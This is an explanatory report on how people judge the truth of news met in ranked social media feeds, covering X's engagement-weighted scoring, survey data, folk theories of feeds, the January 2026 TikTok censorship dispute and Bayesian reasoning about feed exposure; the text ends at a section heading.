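# How users reason about algorithmic feed curation when judging whether online news is true

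## How do people get news from ranked feeds?

A ranked feed is a list of posts that software chooses and orders separately for each user, a process researchers call *algorithmic curation*. The usual method, *engagement-based ranking*, orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all offer ranked feeds, where news appears among family photos, jokes and ads. Users have to decide whether to believe the news stories they see there, often knowing little about the publisher and nothing about why the story appeared.

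Suppose a woman opens her feed on the bus and the third post has the headline "City to demolish Mill Bridge". She crosses that bridge every day and has heard nothing about a demolition. She does not recognise the outlet. A line above the post shows that a former colleague reposted it, and the post has 2,100 likes and 640 replies. A small grey label reads "Recommended for you".

She has five cues: the outlet's name, the colleague, the counts, the label and the position. Her colleague pressed a button, perhaps because she believed the story or because it made her angry. The counts come from strangers and are what researchers call a *bandwagon cue*, a displayed sign of how many others liked, shared or endorsed a post. Software sets the label and the position using predictions about the woman herself. All five cues could appear on her screen without anyone checking the city's plans for the bridge.

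### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X is the easiest platform to examine because it has published much of its ranking code, while most platforms keep theirs confidential.

1. Software gathers candidates. In the code that X published in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found a pool of some 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts match her past interests.
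2. A machine-learning model estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will take each of a list of actions: like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the weight for that action, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals, makes some adjustments, removes posts that break certain rules and sends the rest to the screen.

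The third step is the heart of it:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The model's probabilities are forecasts that can be right or wrong. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) points out that the weights instead express the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

This example applies the formula to two invented posts with invented probabilities. The weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, are real and come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code that X published in August 2026. One post is accurate and dull, and the other is the story the woman saw, which is wrong in this example.

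| | "Council delays repairs to Mill Bridge" (accurate) | "City to demolish Mill Bridge" (inaccurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 10%, giving 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 4%, giving 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Chance that she replies | 1%, giving 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 4%, giving 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The inaccurate post scores more than twice as high as the other one because the reader is more likely to reply to it, although she is less than half as likely to like it. Under the weights that Twitter published in 2023, which Li and Gao give as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, the gap would have been wider, with 0.56 for the inaccurate post and 0.185 for the other.

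The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. In the posts from the 2024 US election that Li and Gao analysed, those linking to low-credibility sites drew a smaller share of their engagement as replies than those linking to high-credibility sites. Whether ranking favours falsehood overall is an empirical question that can't be settled by arithmetic alone.

Small changes reverse the order. X adds 15 to the reply weight when a post is original and its author and the user follow each other. If a neighbour with whom she had that connection had written the post with the accurate story, its score would rise to 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25, and it would appear above the false one. A passenger in the next seat who does not know the neighbour would still see the false story above the accurate one.

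Predicted negative actions lower a post's score. The weight for a predicted report (a complaint to the platform) is −234, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the woman would report the demolition story takes 0.234 off its score, enough to push it down her feed. Readers who report false posts can therefore push such posts down by influencing the model's predictions. But people also report true posts that offend them, and the formula gives both kinds of report the same weight.

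The weights multiply probabilities, not counts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* discusses this because some people had misread the weights and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The 2,100 likes that the woman can see are not a separate term in the score. The model also scores each candidate post separately against the user's history, so an article in the pool that contradicts the demolition story has no effect on that story's score.

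A post's score also doesn't fully determine its position. The August 2026 code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. It can also move a post from a small account up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth slot to see how people react. Ad placement can then change the order again.

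### Where accuracy comes in

A platform could add accuracy to the formula by having a model estimate the probability that a post is true and giving that estimate a weight. In practice, platforms that account for accuracy usually do so through separate rules and labels, such as a fact-checker's warning on a post or a policy that removes certain false claims.

X's For You feed scores posts by predicting what the user will do. The description that X (2026) released in May lists fifteen predictions: the chances that the user will like, reply, repost, quote, click, open the author's profile, watch a video, enlarge a photo, share, linger, follow the author, mark the post as uninteresting, block the author, mute the author, or report the post. The model learns what is relevant from each user's past behaviour, and X states that it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from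 the system. A filter screens for spam, violence and gore after the ranking.

The larger August release has about sixty predictions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the same split between ranking and filtering. Ranking sets the order of posts, and a separate visibility system then allows each post, puts it behind a warning screen or drops it. That system applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a recommended post has in one sense been checked more strictly than one from an account the user follows. The checks include a spam classifier that X tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if it also flags some innocent posts.

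Labels can change a post's score. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary by the X user Mick on the code as it stood in early December 2026, describes a new label for posts that fish for replies. A post with this label gets no points for predicted replies, so the demolition story would fall from 0.22 to 0.02 if it were labelled. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. The label identifies bait, whether or not the post is true. The closest thing to a judgement of sources in his account is a penalty for a pinned post that links to a "low-rated" site, and he does not explain who does the rating.

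Feeds leave truth out of their ranking scores for a practical reason, which is that they rank posts within minutes of publication, when, as Li and Gao note, no verdict on the claim exists yet. Predicting whether someone will reply is much easier because the platform has an enormous record of past replies to learn from.

Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the user's screen and found thirteen points where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that decide which posts the system filters and how it ranks them were among the hardest to inspect. They also repeat the caution that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting the technology site TechCrunch, reported that X's August 2026 codebase was 10 to 15 times its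 previous size and included the weights.

The weights also change quickly. By Mick's reading, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by early December, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. A user who learned the formula in the summer would have had some of the numbers wrong by winter, though the form of the sum has stayed the same since 2023.

### How many people meet news this way

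The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys news audiences around the world each year. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. On average, 54% use social media and video networks for news, while 52% use television and 51% use news organisations' own websites and apps. This is the first time that the networks have ranked above both other sources.

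Social media and video networks have not grown much as a news source since 2021, when they stood at 56%, television at 64% and news sites at 63%, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026). But people now depend on them more. They are the main source of news for 30% of people, up from 22% five years ago, and the only source for 12%, double the share in 2020.

The 54% is a rough guide to how many people get news from ranked feeds. It includes people who go to YouTube to look for a particular news programme, and it leaves out personalised feeds such as Google Discover, which offers articles based on a phone user's interests and searches. It also covers a great deal of news from established publishers, whose stories circulate on the same networks.

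Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons. X and YouTube are the only networks that more than half of users consider a useful way of getting news. One 28-year-old British woman told the institute's researchers that she had not realised "the full extent to which I rely on Instagram for news". Only 36% of those asked about social media say they always or often click through to the original story, and people may well overstate how often they do. The rest judge whether a story is true from the headline and the cues around it in the feed.

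Across the 48 markets, 37% of people say they trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the institute began measuring in 2015. The figure is 22% for news on social media and 20% for answers from AI chatbots, which 10% of people now use for news each week. Worry about false or misleading content online has risen four points in a year, to 62%. According to the institute, people know social networks are less reliable but stay because everything else they want is there. It expects overall trust in news to keep falling because a growing share of what people call "the news" reaches them through channels they trust less.

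### Credibility, discernment, exposure and susceptibility

The survey figures describe attitudes to whole categories of news, but a person can distrust news on social media in general and still believe a particular story there. Researchers use four other measures to study how people respond to individual stories, and these measures are easy to confuse with one another.

*Perceived credibility* is how believable a person rates a story, whether or not it is true. *Discernment* is how well a person tells true stories from false ones, measured by subtracting their belief in false stories from their belief in true ones. *Exposure* is how much false news a person sees, and *susceptibility* is how readily they believe it.

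Suppose an experiment shows half its participants headlines with a "recommended" label and the other half the same headlines without it. A higher average credibility rating in the labelled group would show that the label makes stories more believable, but not that it harms discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, because the label may have raised ratings of both equally. If every headline was true, the researchers could not calculate discernment at all.

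A person can also become less susceptible to false news while becoming less discerning. If a man believes 70 of every 100 true stories he sees and 30 of every 100 false ones, his discernment is 40 points. Suppose he then reads about how feeds manipulate people, grows warier, and now believes 50 of the true stories and 20 of the false ones. His susceptibility has fallen by a third, but his discernment has also fallen, to 30 points, because his belief in true stories dropped more than his belief in false ones. Only experiments that include both kinds of story can show whether distrust of feeds has this effect in practice.

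Experiments also don't capture people's usual exposure to false news, because the experimenter normally chooses what participants see, while at home the ranking algorithm does. Suppose someone sees 20 false stories a month and believes 30% of them, or six. If a training course halves that rate to 15%, but a change in the ranking weights triples the number of false stories in her feed that month, she will believe nine. A study of the course would still correctly find that it made her less likely to believe a false story.

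Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking in a simulation and measured how much exposure different scoring rules gave to low-credibility posts. The simulation can compare rules that outsiders could not switch on and off at X itself, but it does not include readers deciding what to believe. It also classifies each post by the reputation of the site it links to, so it counts a true article on a disreputable site as low-credibility but not a false one on a respected site. If the woman's unfamiliar outlet had been on the list of low-credibility sites, her encounter with the demolition story would have added to the simulation's count whether or not she believed the headline.

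## What do users think the algorithm is doing?

The woman on the bus has probably never seen X's ranking code, but she may still have an idea of why the demolition story reached her. Perhaps she thinks the app tracks which bridge she crosses, or shows her whatever her former colleague reposts. Researchers call a user's informal explanation of how the feed works a *folk theory*. Her folk theory affects how she interprets the story's presence in her feed, and so how she judges the headline. If she believes the feed contains everything her contacts post, she will think the story is there because someone posted it, but it will look like a recommendation if she believes the app picks out what matters.

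### Users who did not know about the filter

Some users do not know that their feed is ranked. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, with quotas for gender, age, ethnicity and income to roughly match the US population. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They expected to see the post, and when they missed a friend's post they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

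The researchers then opened FeedVis, a tool they had built that displays two columns. One lists every story the participant's friends posted over up to a week, and the other lists only the stories Facebook put in the feed. Fifteen of the participants who had not known about the filter were very surprised by how much longer the first column was.

Seven of them had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post, and a few thought that those friends had left Facebook. One woman, on finding the hidden posts of someone she knew, said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". Her reasoning was sensible given her belief that Facebook showed her every post, since a friend's silence would then have been informative.

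The 15 people who knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything that hundreds of friends post, so something must be choosing which posts to show. Everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew, and so did all seven people who ran a page or group, where Facebook reports how many people each post reached. Neither years on Facebook nor number of friends made a noticeable difference to whether someone knew.

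The study is more than a decade old and its 40 participants came from one part of Illinois, so the 62.5% figure can't be used to estimate how many people are unaware of ranking today. Its findings on how people reacted to learning about the ranking are probably more durable. Many were angry at first, but by the end of the session more than half had come to appreciate the filter, often because the hidden posts were birthday greetings and chatter between other people. When asked to rearrange a sample of shown and hidden stories, participants moved only 17% of the stories. Thirty people answered a follow-up email two to six months later, and 24 of them were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Six were less satisfied, some because they now worried about what they were missing. The woman who had misread her friend's silence had stopped using Facebook.

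### Ten theories of the Facebook feed

While exploring FeedVis, the participants thought aloud about why Facebook had shown some stories and hidden others. The researchers' separate paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), sorts their explanations into ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* gives an example of each in a user's words.

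The interviewees talked mainly about friends' posts. The last column of this table extends their theories to the bridge story, as if the woman had seen it on Facebook.

| Theory | What its holder believes | Why the bridge story is in her feed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with people, the more you see of them | She often likes her former colleague's posts |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people | Thousands of strangers reacted to it |
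| Format | Some kinds of post travel further, such as plain text | It is the kind of post that Facebook favours |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you | She and her colleague have a lot in common |
| Original content | Your own photo travels further than a reshared one | Something else must have outweighed the fact that it is a repost |
| Control panel | Your settings and the things you hide shape the feed | She has never hidden stories like it |
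| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly can fill the feed | The colleague or the outlet posts all day |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable | Facebook knows which bridge she crosses |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more | She added the colleague recently |
| Randomness | Facebook picks a share of posts at random | No reason |

None of the ten theories involves Facebook checking whether a story is true. A person who applied most of them consistently could explain the story's position but would have no extra reason to believe it. Two of the theories could still make the story seem more credible. Someone who holds the popularity theory thinks a story's position shows that many people reacted to it, and may assume that so many people would not react to something false. Someone who thinks of Facebook as all-seeing may assume that because it knows her habits,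 it also knows the city's plans.

According to Quartz, Facebook would not disclose precisely how its feed worked, so the researchers could not check how accurate the theories were. X later released code that allows only a partial comparison, because X is a different platform. X gives extra weight to predicted replies on original posts between mutual followers, which loosely matches the original-content theory. The popularity theory fits X less well, because the displayed like count is not a separate term in the score.

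#### What the hints changed

The FeedVis interface showed people many of what designers call *seams*, the visible traces of an automated process. It marked hidden stories and sorted friends by how often Facebook showed their posts. These hints helped people quickly develop theories of the ranking, including people who an hour earlier had not known that Facebook ranked anything. They also made plans based on their theories.

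This is evidence that hints prompt people to theorise, but it does not establish that their theories are right. The study also had no comparison group, since all the participants used FeedVis, whether or not they had known about the filter. When the researchers asked how they would control what they saw, participants drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to change their feeds. One, asked how she would get her cousin's story to appear, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

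A wrong theory of how something works can still be useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home thermostats. A thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature, but some people treat it as a valve and turn it up further to get more heat. In some cases, they use less energy than people with the correct theory.

### Where the theories come from

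DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at and around a university in the American Midwest about how they thought a platform chose the audience for their own posts. Twelve talked about Facebook, ten about Instagram and six about Twitter. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on an index card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to represent the ranking. Most people produced a ranked list or a rough flowchart. The interviewers then added cards for factors the participant had not mentioned, such as location or celebrity, asked for a revised layout, and went through it card by card, asking where each idea had come from. If a participant asked whether an idea was correct, the interviewers said they did not know.

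People drew their ideas from what they saw happen to posts on the platform and from sources outside it. Most theories combined several pieces of information, so one person might hold a version of the popularity theory along with ideas about timing and friends. Some people revised their theories easily when new cards appeared, and others hardly at all. DeVito and colleagues argue that people consider a theory good enough if it helps them reach the audience they want.

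That standard works fairly well for people who post, because a post that flops gives them some feedback. Readers judging news get much less. If the woman believes the bridge story because she thinks the feed promotes important local news, nothing on her screen will show her that she is wrong. When the bridge is still standing a year later, she may have forgotten why she believed the story.

Users get poor feedback even on their ordinary actions. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues ran design workshops in 2024 with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants had many cause-and-effect explanations for their feeds, but could not clearly connect what they did on an app with the changes they then saw. The workshops were about wellbeing, but they suggest that people keep theorising even when they cannot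 test their theories.

All these studies use small groups, which works for finding out what theories exist but doesn't show how common each one is. Surveys can reach more people. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) asked 3,375 people for metaphors, rather than explanations, for the Facebook feed and Twitter. They then used further samples of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors into underlying theories.

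### From theories of the feed to theories of the news

The theories so far concern why a post appears. Other interviewers have asked people how news reaches them and how they know what to believe.

Benjamin Toff and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen interviewed 43 people in the UK who seldom used conventional news, more than half of them from working-class backgrounds. Nieman Lab's *Saying “I can just Google it” and then actually Googling it* (2018) describes the three folk theories they identified and notes that Google's Digital News Initiative paid for the research.

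The first theory was "news finds me". Interviewees relied on Facebook, other networks and the people they knew to deliver whatever they needed to know. One of them, Emily, said that if she needed to know something, somebody would probably knock at her door and tell her. On this theory, the bridge story's arrival counts in its favour, because the story ought to arrive if the council really is planning a demolition. If no story arrives, that is a sign that nothing important has happened. Homero Gil de Zúñiga and two colleagues had already measured this belief in a 2017 study, calling it *news-finds-me perception*. Experiments on it belong with the evidence on trust in algorithmic selection.

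The second was "the information is out there". Interviewees believed they could easily find more about any subject, mostly through Google. They used this belief as a safeguard against the first theory, since they could always look up a doubtful story. But Toff and Nielsen stress that saying "I just Google it" is different from routinely doing it. The woman on the bus could search for the council's plans in a minute. If she is confident that she could, she may not feel the need, and may get off the bus half-believing the headline and thinking, without having tested it, that she is hard to fool.

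Many interviewees also shared a third theory, "I don't know what to believe". They felt overloaded, had little trust in the media or politics, and doubted their own ability to sort good information from bad. One did not know which newspaper was the most accurate or how to find out, except by typing the question into Google. Someone in this position could not say whether the bridge story was true, even if the same headline came from the city's most careful newspaper. Toff and Nielsen found that their interviewees often had more confidence in social media and search engines than in themselves.

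A person can hold all three beliefs at once, and which one she uses to judge the bridge story may depend on how much time she has. The interviewees were people who avoid news, so the mix of beliefs could differ among the majority who don't.

#### What people think misinformation is

In *Folk Models of Misinformation on Social Media*, Sharevski, Devine and colleagues (2023) asked the more basic question of what users think false content is. They surveyed 235 Americans with open-ended questions and followed up with 64 of them. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and included only people who said they had encountered misinformation on social media. Nearly half leaned left and about a fifth leaned right. The researchers identified five models, each of which would lead the woman to look for something different in the bridge story.

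- **Political argument.** This was the most common model. Misinformation is a selective use of facts to win an argument or set an agenda. She would ask who gains if people think the bridge is coming down, and might dismiss an accurate story because the mayor's opponents were spreading it.
- **Out-of-context narrative.** Here the facts may be real but someone has moved them into an improbable setting. This was the second most common model. She would wonder whether the headline was about another Mill Bridge, or an old plan that the council has dropped.
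- **Inherently fallacious information.** Misinformation is whatever contradicts known facts, regardless of context or motive. She would look for the council's plans.
- **External propaganda.** Foreign actors spread content that shifts between true and false to suit their purposes. A local bridge seems an unlikely target, so she might drop her guard.
- **Entertainment.** Misinformation is a joke or a piece of sarcasm with some loose connection to fact. She would suspect satire and scroll on.

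Sharevski and colleagues had expected most people to hold the third model, the only one in which checking a claim against the facts is enough to decide whether it is misinformation. People who hold the political model consider a story's source and purpose first, and may count a true but one-sided headline as misinformation. This complicates surveys that ask people how much misinformation they see.

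None of the five definitions involves ranking. Participants blamed foreign actors and other users, whom they called gullible, ignorant and harsher things. To judge a post, some consulted scientific data or fact-checks, and some relied on gut feeling or on odd wording and formatting. A person can therefore have an elaborate theory of false news in which the feed is only where they come across it.

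#### The rabbit hole

*COVID-19 Misinformation Through the Lens of Young Black and Latinx Michiganders* (Woolford, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports on four online focus groups in 2021, in which 24 Black and Latinx people aged 18 to 29 discussed the pandemic. Participants thought that algorithms kept people in a bubble of misinformation by showing them more of whatever they had already looked at, without anyone checking it. One said it was hard to see anything else from inside such a "rabbit hole". Another described how someone unsure about the vaccine would see post after post from other doubters, come to feel that "everyone's saying this", and decide against it.

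This theory gives the woman a more specific reason to doubt the bridge story than general suspicion. If she has recently lingered on angry posts about the council, she should expect to see more of them, and ten in a row would not amount to ten pieces of evidence. The theory can also lead people to reject true stories. If she were interested in bridges, the feed would show her accurate articles about them by the same process, and she would wrongly reject those articles if she treated "the algorithm is showing me this again" as a sign of falsehood.

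The participants mostly described the rabbit hole as something that happens to other people. All were in formal education, which they credited with helping them spot misinformation. Woolford and colleagues say future work should examine how far vigilant young adults are affected themselves. The focus groups cannot show this, because nobody tested the participants on true and false stories.

### The case of TikTok in January 2026

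On 22 January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American owners took over TikTok's US business. One of the lead investors was Oracle, a technology company headed by Larry Ellison, a close ally of President Trump. In the days that followed, Americans posted about protests against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and about the fatal shooting of a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis.

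On Sunday 25 January TikTok began to malfunction, preventing millions of Americans from posting videos, opening their feeds or seeing current engagement figures, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok US Blames Power Outage for Glitches After Landmark Deal* (2026). Some videos had no views. Allyn (2026) reported in *TikTok is investigating why some users can’t write ‘Epstein’ in messages* that the app was also refusing some private messages containing the name of Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender whose connection to Trump had been a political problem for the administration for months. Many users concluded that the new owners were suppressing videos about immigration raids and Epstein. The hashtag #TikTokCensorship spread on X, and people downloaded rival apps.

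That Monday, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an investigation. According to Fortune (2026), he said his office had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed content critical of Trump. But a video's lack of views does not show that it was suppressed, because the reason for the missing views was what people disputed.

TikTok instead blamed a power cut at an Oracle data centre, which Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jan. 29)* (2026) attributed to a severe winter storm. The company said the power cut had caused "a cascading systems failure" that led to bugs, slow loading and failed posts. According to Techeconomy, it told creators who saw zero views or likes that this was a display error, and it said that videos of the Minnesota incident had been available since Saturday. It also denied changing its moderation rules or its algorithm. The explanation was awkward because Oracle was the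 company that suspicious users already suspected.

#### Why both explanations fitted

Suppose a man in Minneapolis uploads a video of an immigration raid that Sunday and it stays at zero views. He knows that the app got new owners on Thursday and who they are. The table shows what he and others noticed and how well each explanation accounts for it.

| What people noticed | If the owners were suppressing political videos | If a data centre had failed |
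|---|---|---|
| A raid video with zero views | Expected | Expected, since the counters were wrong |
| A raid video that would not upload | Expected | Expected, since requests were timing out |
| Fewer political videos in the main feed | Expected | Possible, since few new posts of any kind were getting through |
| Trouble three days after the sale | Expected | A coincidence, but there was a storm |
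| Recipe videos failing too | Hard to explain | Expected |
| A message naming Epstein refused, with a notice about community guidelines | Expected | Hard to explain |

Only the last two rows distinguish between the explanations. The man could not easily check the recipe row, because he was posting about the raid and could not see other people's failed uploads. He would have had to look beyond his own account, for instance at Downdetector, a site where users report faults. According to Techeconomy, it logged more than 615,000 reports in a single weekend that January.

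The Epstein messages are harder to dismiss, because a notice that cites the rules looks like moderation and is not an obvious result of a power cut. Allyn found in tests that some users could send the name and others could not. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was investigating.

DeVito (2021) observes that platforms change constantly and give users few cues about what changed or when. In January, users had one very prominent cue, the news of the sale, and hardly any sign that a power supply had failed in a distant building.

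#### The keyword analysis

Eight academics examined the accusations in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), using data from New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics. They tracked public posts that mentioned ICE, Alex Pretti or Renee Good, whom an ICE agent had killed. For comparison, they also tracked posts containing "trump", "epstein" and two words unrelated to the dispute, "recipe" and "oscar". The longer comparison ran from 1 to 29 January, covering both the changeover and the outage.

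Posts on all of these topics dropped to almost zero on 25 January. Mentions of ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of both political and non-political videos also collapsed, then began to rebound. No comparable change followed the sale on 22 January. If the owners had been suppressing political videos in bulk, non-political videos such as recipes should have been unaffected, so the result strongly favours the outage as the cause.

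The researchers could not rule out a small number of removals, which would not show in totals this large. TikTok might also have held back anti-Trump posts, if such cases were rare or if extra pro-Trump posts with the same keywords filled the gap. The researchers had no access to private messages, so they could not explain the Epstein block, and other keywords might have given different results. They could see total views but not what the main feed recommended to any individual. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight researchers, said that TikTok could say almost anything about changes to its algorithm and outsiders could not verify it.

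They also warned that false accusations do harm, through an effect they named the "Suspect's Dividend". If the public will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, the company loses little by actually favouring it and may as well collect the benefits. The name plays on the "Liar's Dividend", the advantage liars gain when people know that fakes are common and so can't be sure that damning evidence is real.

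The argument is plausible, but there is no evidence that any company has reasoned this way, and it depends on outsiders being unable to tell a guilty platform from an innocent one. If researchers could inspect the recommendations, they could show whether an accusation against a company was true. The same academics ask for this access. The uproar may have helped their case by prompting official demands for an inquiry, although the data mostly did not support the accusation behind it.

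#### Counting views as proof

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey of how people decide that a platform has *shadowbanned* them, or reduced their visibility without notice. The most common way, at 44%, was to notice a drop in engagement. Another 42% checked whether they could see their posts from a second account.

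Ibrahim and Girmay then tested the method on a larger scale. In April 2026 they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they pooled all the hourly readings to compare the two sides of the Israel/Palestine issue, the odds of the gap in views per follower arising by chance appeared to be below one in 10¹⁴⁰.

That figure came from counting hourly readings of the same video as separate observations. A video's views at three o'clock are almost the same as its views at two, so a hundred hourly readings add little information beyond the first. When Ibrahim and Girmay gave each account a single value, the gap disappeared. They also shuffled the political labels at random, so that no real difference could exist, and pooling the hourly readings still produced a significant difference 95% of the time.

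The median pro-Palestinian account also had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one. Views do not grow in proportion to followers, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look suppressed. Creators who compare their numbers with a rival's can make the same mistake.

Their result does not fully clear TikTok, because with 31 accounts on Trump and 25 on Israel/Palestine, they could rule out only large gaps in reach. Even if pro-Trump accounts truly had greater reach in 70 of every 100 random pairings with anti-Trump accounts, that gap would fall within the study's margin of error. On immigration enforcement, the subject of the January complaints, they had only 11 accounts and drew no conclusion.

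Few users will run such an analysis, and a belief in suppression can outlast the outage that prompted it. That belief also changes how a person reads the news. If the woman on the bus searches TikTok for Mill Bridge and finds no other posts about a demolition, she has some reason to doubt the headline. But if she is convinced that the app suppresses stories that embarrass the authorities, she can take the lack of posts as a sign that the headline is true.

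## Is being shown a story evidence that it is true?

The woman on the bus has read the headline "City to demolish Mill Bridge" and knows that her feed showed it to her. She can reason from that fact just as she can from the outlet's name. If feeds like hers are more likely to show a story if it is true than if it is false, the story's appearance supports the headline. If they are more likely to show it if it is false, its appearance counts against the headline. If they are equally likely to show it in both cases, its appearance is not evidence either way.

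Ranking software can favour true stories without checking facts. If people replied more often to accurate posts, a feed that ranked by predicted replies would show accurate posts more often.

### How far a feed position should move a belief

*Bayes' rule*, a theorem of probability, gives the right size for the change in her belief. It is simplest in odds. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the rule is a single multiplication:

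odds after seeing the story = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here, it is the chance that the feed would show her the story if the city is going to demolish the bridge, divided by the chance that it would if the city is not. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds, so odds of 1.5 become 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%.

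Suppose she starts out thinking the story is 60% likely to be true, after weighing the outlet, her colleague's repost and the state of the bridge. The table shows the rule applied to three imaginary feeds, with invented percentages.

| Feed | Chance it shows her the story if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours false stories | 2% | 3% | 0.67 | 50% |
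| Favours neither | 3% | 3% | 1 | 60% |
| Favours true stories | 4% | 1% | 4 | 86% |

If the feed favours false stories, her odds fall from 1.5 to 1.0, an even chance. If it favours true ones, they rise to 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

How much seeing the story should change her belief depends only on the ratio between the chance that the app would show it to her if it were true and the chance if it were false. If both chances were a thousand times smaller, she should end up with the same belief. The rarity of being picked has no bearing on whether the story about the bridge is true, because the app picked every post on her screen out of millions. That rarity may still make her feel that the story must matter.

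Distrust of a feed also justifies only limited doubt about a story. If a reader starts out 60% confident that a story is true, and believes her feed shows false stories 1.5 times as readily as true ones, her confidence should fall only to 50%. That is a reason to check the story, but not to call it false. For the feed alone to lower her confidence to 5%, she would have to believe that it shows false stories about 28 times as readily as true ones.

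She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a feed favours true stories only because it favours famous newspapers, which are usually right. If she has already taken the newspaper's name into account, the story's position in the feed adds no further evidence. She needs the ratio for true and false stories from the same outlet, which can be much closer to 1 than the ratio for all stories.

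### Five posts about the same bridge

By evening the woman has seen five posts about the demolition. Suppose one post alone would warrant a ratio of 1.5, which is mild evidence that the story is true. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each of the five posts, they rise from 1.5 to about 11.4, and her belief rises to 92%.

That would be right if five people had each learned of the demolition separately, for example by reading the council's minutes, talking to an engineer or photographing a notice on the railings. But if four of the accounts copied the first, they would have posted whether or not the story was true, so each copy has a ratio of 1 once she has counted the first post. Her odds should rise to 2.25, a belief of 69%. If the five posts came from two separate discoveries, her belief should be 77%.

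A sceptic can make the same mistake in the other direction. Someone who gave each of five posts a likelihood ratio of two-thirds and multiplied them all would lower their confidence in the story from 60% to 16%, even though four of the posts were copies of the first.

Ranked feeds make copies likely, because when she lingers on one post about the bridge, the feed shows her more of them. X's penalty on an author's second post does not prevent this, because five different accounts can copy one story. The number of posts is therefore a poor guide to how many people found the story independently. If all five posts share a photograph, an odd phrase or a link to the same article, they probably come from one source.

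### A feed built from her own clicks

Suppose people have written 100 posts about how the council maintains its roads and bridges, 40 of them critical and 60 favourable. The woman tends to pause on complaints, so the ranking shows her half of the critical posts and a fifth of the favourable ones. She sees 20 critical posts and 12 favourable ones and concludes that most people think the council is doing badly. A neighbour with the opposite habits sees 30 favourable posts and 8 critical ones and concludes that almost everyone is content.

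She could correct for this if she knew the rates at which her feed shows critical and favourable posts. If it shows one in two critical posts and one in five favourable ones, the 20 critical posts she saw came from a total of 40, and the 12 favourable posts from a total of 60. But no platform tells her the rates. Without them, agreement in her feed is weak evidence about the council, because she would see plenty of complaints whether or not the council deserved them.

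A post that contradicts a user's views deserves extra weight for being rare in her feed only if the ranking lets true posts of that kind through at a higher rate than false ones. If it holds back all such posts at the same rate, the ratio of those two rates is 1, and seeing the post is not evidence that it is true.

#### People who ignored what they could not see

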